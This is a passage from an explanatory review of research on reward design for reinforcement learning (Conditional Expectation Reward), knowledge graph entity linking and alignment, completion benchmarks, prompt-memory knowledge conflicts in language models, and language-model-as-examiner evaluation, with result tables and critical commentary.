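CER gives the correct paraphrase three times the reward it gives "Yes". An exact match does not guarantee the highest reward, since the paraphrase also gets slightly more than the reference answer. This happens because "No" follows the confused solution relatively more often.

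Xiao and colleagues give an example from training, a question about how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in 3. The right answer, 14, earned a reward of 0.752, while the wrong answers 13 and 94 earned 0.313 and 0.00004. Xiao and colleagues attribute the reward for 13 to its closeness to 14, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance. More likely, reasoning that leads to 13 is often one mistake away from 14, so the model gives both answers some probability after the same solution.

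### Same average as exact matching, different training

Xiao and colleagues prove that CER and exact matching have the same expected value. If we draw an answer from the model and then draw a new solution from among those that lead to that answer, the new solution has the same distribution as the model's solutions in general. The average CER is therefore the average probability of the reference answer over all solutions, which is how often the model gives the reference answer. The average reward under exact matching is the same, because exact matching gives a reward of 1 when the model gives the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

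In the quantum example, if the two solutions are equally likely, the model answers "No" 45% of the time, so exact matching gives an average reward of 0.45. CER gives the same average reward but spreads it over all the answers.

Training with CER has a different effect from training with exact matching because the training algorithm doesn't follow the full gradient, meaning the direction in which the average reward rises fastest. If it did, the effects would be the same. The policy model's parameters determine both which answers the model gives and the CER for each answer. Xiao and colleagues hold the reward fixed when they calculate the gradient, which leaves out the second effect. The training therefore makes an answer more probable if its reward is above average for that question and less probable if it is below. With an average of 0.45, both rewards make "No" more probable, but CER also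 makes the paraphrase more probable, while exact matching makes it less probable.

### Results with Qwen3

The experiments used two small models that had not yet had this kind of training, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. Xiao and colleagues trained them either on 50,000 university-level questions from subjects such as physics, chemistry and finance, or on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy over six tests, four in mathematics and two general, in per cent:

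| Reward used in training | 4B, general data | 8B, general data | 4B, mathematics data | 8B, mathematics data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.8 | 38.9 | 30.8 | 38.9 |
| Exact matching | 46.5 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 44.7 |
| Rule-based checker | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| General-verifier | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 50.3 |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 50.8 |
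| Rule-based checker and CER, averaged | 49.0 | 52.5 | 48.2 | 51.4 |

General-verifier is a separate language model trained to compare answers with the reference answer. VeriFree rewards a solution based on how probable the reference answer is given that solution, regardless of the answer the model gave.

CER beats exact matching by 2 to 7 points. On general data, it leads the next-best single reward by only 1.0 and 0.5 points, and on mathematics data it falls just short of the rule-based checker. The tables give no margins of error, so these small differences may be due to chance. Averaging CER with the rule-based reward scored highest in all four columns, which suggests that each makes up for some of the other's mistakes. The two general tests are multiple-choice, so the results do not directly show whether CER improves the free-form answers that motivated it.

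CER reuses the 16 solutions that training already generates for each question, but calculating all the probabilities takes time. Training the 4B model on general data took 67.4 hours on four Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 57.5 with General-verifier and 54.7 with the rule-based checker. With only four solutions in the formula, training took 55.6 hours and the model still averaged 48.0%.

### Where CER stops working

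CER needs a reference answer for every question, so it can't be used for requests such as drafting a letter or giving advice, where developers still rely on reward models. It also gives credit to wrong answers. A reward of 0.313 for 13 may be useful early in training, when an almost correct solution is progress, but in arithmetic 13 is as wrong as 94. And because the policy model supplies the probabilities, its errors affect the reward. If it almost never gives the reference answer, every answer gets a reward close to zero, which provides little signal for training.

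Xiao and colleagues did not test for style bias either. The formula does not directly reward long solutions, but they do not report whether training changed the length or formatting of the model's responses.

Long reasoning may cause a different problem. Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, studied rewards based on the probability a model assigns to the reference answer after its solution, as in VeriFree. As solutions grew longer, those ending in right answers and those ending in wrong ones received more similar rewards, so the training algorithm had less to distinguish them by. The paper's main comparison did not include CER, but CER uses the same probabilities. Xiao and colleagues capped responses at 4,096 tokens during training, so their results don't show how CER would perform with much longer reasoning.

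## Testing what systems know, from knowledge graphs to language models

Conditional Expectation Reward works only for questions with a known answer. Much of Cao's other research is about collecting such answers and testing whether a system has learned them. The earlier papers deal with knowledge graphs and the later ones with language models.

### Matching a name to the right entity

A news report on a cricket match mentions Hussain, whom England did not need for its one-day team, scoring 158 runs for Essex. Before a program can add anything from this report to a knowledge graph, it has to work out that "England" means the England cricket team, and not the country or the football team. Researchers call this task entity linking. Cao, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Collective Entity Linking*, used the other names in the text as clues:

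1. Look up each name in a dictionary built largely from Wikipedia titles and links, and keep the ten likeliest entities.
2. Describe each candidate in numbers, including how often the name refers to it and how well it fits the surrounding words.
3. Connect it to the candidates for the three names before and the three after, more strongly where two entities are closely related.
4. Run a graph neural network, which updates each candidate's description using those of its neighbours, so that candidates on a shared topic reinforce one another.
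5. Turn the results into probabilities and choose the highest.

The training data came from about a million links in 50,000 Wikipedia articles, where editors had already matched the names to entities.

Using the neighbouring names raised the program's probability for the cricket team from 0.20 to 0.72 and lowered the country's from 0.42 to 0.23. Over four test sets, the method averaged an F1 score of 0.84, against 0.81 for the best earlier systems. F1 combines the share of links that are right with the share of names that get a right link, and 1 is perfect. The neighbours helped most where names were ambiguous. They raised precision from 0.81 to 0.86 on a hard collection, but only from 0.89 to 0.91 on an easy one with about two names per document.

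### Matching entities across two graphs

Separate graphs often describe the same things, and merging them requires entity alignment, or finding the entries that stand for the same entity. *Multi-Channel Graph Neural Network for Entity Alignment* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with Jilin City, which lies in the Chinese province of Jilin. Programs usually match entities that have similar neighbours. But the Chinese graph has much more about the city than the English one, including its dialect and mayor, so the city's Chinese entry looks more like the English entry for the province than the English entry for the city.

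Their method, MuGNN, tries to make the two graphs more alike before comparing them. It first searches each graph for rules, such as "a city has the dialect of its province", and applies them to the other graph. In the English graph, this rule adds the missing fact that people in Jilin City speak Northeastern Mandarin. MuGNN then weights the connections in each graph twice, once to favour informative neighbours and once to play down relations with no counterpart in the other graph, which in this example removes the mayor. A graph neural network turns each weighted version of a graph into a list of numbers for every entity, and MuGNN averages the two lists. Training on known matches moves matching entities closer together and others further apart, and MuGNN then proposes the nearest entity in the other graph as the match.

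On five pairs of graphs, MuGNN ranked the correct match first about 5 percentage points more often than the best earlier method in the comparison. The gain was largest between two English-language graphs, DBpedia and YAGO (from 63.3% to 74.1%). It was small between Chinese and English graphs (from 47.2% to 49.4%), where about half the entities got a wrong match.

The rules could also add many facts of doubtful use. Four rules carried over from YAGO to DBpedia produced 92,923 new facts, and 92,743 of them came from the single rule that anyone on a team is affiliated with it. Cao and colleagues call the rule logically correct but doubt that it helps with alignment.

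### Can anyone infer the missing facts?

Knowledge graphs have large gaps. Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion*, cite a finding that more than 93% of the people in Freebase, a well-known graph, had no place of birth listed. Completion programs are meant to fill such gaps by inferring missing facts from existing ones. To test them, researchers usually hide randomly selected facts and check whether the program recovers them.

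*Are Missing Links Predictable?* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) examined what this procedure requires of a program. One question in FB15k-237, a widely used test, is where a man called David is located. The answer is Florida, but the related training facts give only his birthplace, Atlanta, and his American nationality. Another question is to name a month in which people travel to Zurich. The training facts list the other eleven months, so a program can get the answer, October, by elimination without learning anything about Zurich. Neither failing the first kind of question nor answering the second kind correctly shows how well a program reasons.

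The alternative, InferWiki, takes its facts from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and uses rules instead of a random split to divide them into training and test sets. A program called AnyBURL searched 8.6 million facts for these rules. One rule is that if x is married to y and x is the father of z, then y is the mother of z. When facts in the graph fit the "if" part of a rule, they go into the training set and the conclusion goes into the test set. For example, the training set includes the facts that LeBron James is married to Savannah Brinson and is the father of Bronny James, and the test question is whether Brinson is Bronny's mother.

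People labelled 4,053 of the conclusions that were not in Wikidata as true, false or unknown. "Unknown" here means the statement is wrong but the training facts give no way to tell. The usual practice counts everything absent from a graph as false. Five completion programs classified 80% to 90% of the statements correctly when "unknown" counted as false, and 71% to 80% when they had to recognise it as a separate answer. Some of that drop is due to having three options instead of two. The programs' F1 scores also fell to around 10% when the cut-off scores between the three answers were badly chosen.

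Cao and colleagues also applied their rules to an existing test, CoDEx-M. Only 7,050 of its 20,622 true test and validation facts followed from the training facts. The real share is probably higher, since AnyBURL can't find every line of reasoning, but a random split still seems to produce many questions whose answers can't be inferred.

AnyBURL ranked first on InferWiki, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have had an advantage because it was used to build the test. In the larger version of InferWiki, they found that 15.7% of a sample of randomly generated "false" statements had the wrong label.

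Liu and colleagues, at Oxford and Oslo, make a more basic objection. To learn a rule, a program needs training examples that show the conditions and the conclusion together, and InferWiki puts the conclusions in the test. They also want false statements that catch a program that has learned too simple a rule, such as that every parent is a mother. They describe InferWiki's false statements as random alterations that people then filtered, but others were conclusions of rules that people had checked and rejected. The first objection is harder to answer. The best of the learned models still ranked the right entity first for 68% of the questions in the smaller version, so they had learned something useful, but not necessarily the rules.

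The 2021 paper has a modest connection to the alignment work. Both use automatically discovered rules to infer missing facts, and the 2021 paper cites the alignment work when it names inference across several graphs as a future direction.

### When the prompt contradicts the model

In the Singapore CV, Cao lists three directions for research on language models: understanding their knowledge, attributing it, and improving their reasoning. A language model has no list of facts to inspect, so researchers must infer what it knows from its answers. Those answers also depend on the prompt, which may contain a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training.

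Ying, Cao (the corresponding author) and colleagues studied such conflicts in seven models in *Intuitive or Dependent?* (2023). They adapted 11,684 multiple-choice questions from four existing collections, two about facts and two about common sense. Each question came with one passage supporting the right answer and another supporting a wrong one. For the factual questions, ChatGPT made the misleading passage by replacing the right name with a wrong one.

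Each model first answered without any passage. When its answer was right, the researchers asked again with the misleading passage and recorded how often the model kept its answer. When its answer was wrong, they supplied the correct passage and recorded how often the model changed to the right answer. They also calculated a style score, the share of cases in which the model stuck to its memory minus the share in which it followed the passage. A score of 1 means the model always relied on memory, and −1 means it always followed the passage.

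| Model | Kept a right answer despite a misleading passage (%) | Took the right answer from a correct passage (%) | Style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50 | 88 | −0.10 |
| Bard | 54 | 68 | −0.01 |
| ChatGPT | 32 | 79 | −0.43 |
| Claude | 34 | 57 | −0.43 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 24 | 62 | −0.46 |
| Vicuna-13B | 25 | 48 | −0.31 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 21 | 0.39 |

All seven models were better at accepting a correct passage than at resisting a misleading one, though for LLaMA-13B the difference was only one point. Even GPT-4 gave up a right answer half the time after reading a misleading passage. But some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, which wouldn't show that the model knew the answer. It's also debatable whether following the passage is always a mistake. Ying and colleagues mention a user who redefines π, and a model that kept using 3.14 would be ignoring that user.

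LLaMA-13B is the only model that tended to rely on memory, and the only one without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The researchers suggest that this training makes models depend on the prompt, which is plausible but rests on one exception. Relying on memory didn't help LLaMA-13B much. Given its other two results, its style score can be that high only if it repeated most of its earlier wrong answers.

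Warning the models that a passage might be misleading made them choose the wrong answer less often but give more replies such as "I don't know", so the overall results hardly changed. Telling a model to play a role, relying either on memory or only on the prompt, worked better. GPT-4's style score moved by 0.8 between the two roles, compared with 0.15 for LLaMA-13B. With the more suitable role for each kind of passage, GPT-4's average over the two tests rose from 69% to 80%. To get that improvement, a developer would have to know in advance which passages to trust. Ying and colleagues propose using the estimated quality of the search results as a guide.

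### Facts that change

Such conflicts also arise naturally, because facts change after a model's training ends. *EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares versions of Wikidata and Wikipedia from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024, and sorts facts about people into three groups. Stable facts stayed the same, evolved facts changed, and uncharted facts first appeared after January 2024, the assumed end of the models' training. The resulting dataset has 10,264 questions, some of which require chaining two or three facts. Because the procedure is automatic, researchers can repeat it with later dates for newer models.

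The team used the questions to compare two ways of updating a model. Retrieval searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and puts the 15 most relevant excerpts into the prompt. Continued training changes the model itself, using either the articles or questions and answers generated from them. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent correct, with training on questions and answers:

| Method | Stable, one fact | Evolved, one fact | Uncharted, one fact | Stable, chained | Evolved, chained | Uncharted, chained |
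|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 31.6 | 7.0 | 10.8 | 22.2 | 14.0 | 17.9 |
| Continued training | 37.0 | 8.5 | 15.2 | 24.4 | 17.3 | 20.6 |
| Retrieval | 77.9 | 49.0 | 72.7 | 19.4 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| Retrieval and training | 82.9 | 57.2 | 78.9 | 24.0 | 20.2 | 24.8 |
| Relevant sentences supplied | 86.9 | 75.2 | 83.5 | 56.4 | 60.3 | 51.3 |

For single facts, retrieval helped far more than training. Its advantage almost disappeared on chained questions, and on stable ones it did worse than memory alone. A question about the birthplace of somebody's spouse doesn't name the spouse, so a search based on its wording is likely to miss the article with the answer. The irrelevant excerpts seem to interfere with the model's memory. Asking the model to check its answers against the excerpts didn't help either, and lowered accuracy on stable single facts from 77.9% to 73.7%.

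Evolved facts were the hardest. With retrieval, Llama scored 49.0% when only current answers counted as correct and 72.7% when outdated answers counted too. So in almost a quarter of cases it gave an old answer despite having newer text in the prompt. Tang and colleagues attribute this to conflict between the model's memory and the text. Another possible cause is that current articles still mention old facts, as a footballer's biography lists former clubs. Memory can't be the whole problem, because Llama did much better on the same questions when it had only the relevant sentence to read.

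The researchers describe retrieval and training as having a "synergistic effect", and their results on evolved single facts support this. Training alone added 1.6 points and retrieval alone added 42.0, but together they added 50.3. The researchers attribute the synergy to the model's updated knowledge. However, training also raised the score from 75.2% to 80.8% when the model was given the relevant sentence, so it may partly have taught the model to read a passage and answer in the expected form. On stable chained questions, the combination did no better than training alone.

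The study tested two small models, Llama and Mistral 7B, which had similar results. The basic search covered only about 15,000 articles, each relevant to at least one question. Adding 370,000 random articles cut Llama's retrieval score on uncharted single facts from 72.7% to 64.9%. The uncharted group also includes some old facts that editors had only just added to Wikidata, which may explain how Llama answered a tenth of these questions from memory.

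### A language model as examiner

EvoWiki marks a short answer by comparing it with the one in Wikidata. This doesn't work for questions with many good answers, such as one about the effects of divorce on children. A language model can mark those answers instead, but it may lack the relevant knowledge. GPT-4 misjudged 18 of another model's answers to 100 factual questions.

*Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (Bai, Ying and colleagues, 2023) therefore had the marker write the questions too, with instructions to cover only things it understood well. Cao is the third of 13 authors, and two of the others, Lei Hou and Juanzi Li, were later Cao's co-authors on RM-Bench. GPT-4, as examiner, wrote ten questions in each of 1,000 subject areas. Human experts checked its own answers to 100 of them and found no mistakes, though the error rate could still be as high as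 about 3%. New questions take little effort to produce, so developers can replace the test before its contents leak into training data. The examiner can also test models more deeply with follow-up questions about correct answers. For example, after one model correctly named silicon as the main material in semiconductors, GPT-4 followed up with a question about silicon's advantages, which the model answered incorrectly.

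GPT-4 marked each answer from 1 to 3 on accuracy, coherence, factuality and comprehensiveness, then gave an overall mark from 1 to 5. It also compared answers in pairs to rank the models. Its overall marks had a correlation of 0.63 with those of human judges, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best of the older automatic measures, which count shared words or compare meanings with a reference answer, reached 0.32. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while the best older measure did so 53% of the time.

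This kind of marking could have the same style bias as the reward models in RM-Bench. One of the four criteria, comprehensiveness, directly favours answers that cover more ground. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that response length and linguistic style might sway an examiner. The comparison with human judges can't rule out this bias, because people may also prefer longer answers, and the answers differed in both quality and style. A direct test would give the examiner the same content in several styles, as RM-Bench does with reward models.

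Some of the results look like the effect of a style bias. Vicuna-13B is LLaMA-13B trained further on conversations, which teaches a model how to present answers more than it adds knowledge. On questions about specific facts, LLaMA-13B got full marks for 84% of its answers and Vicuna for 90%. On analysis questions, the figures were 38% and 98%. Vicuna may have been much better at explaining things, but analysis questions also give an examiner the most freedom to reward a full, fluent answer.

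As a remedy, Bai and colleagues propose peer examination, in which several models take turns setting questions and marking one another's answers, and a vote decides the result. Voting can cancel out a bias peculiar to one examiner, but it would not remove a preference for long answers that most examiners share.
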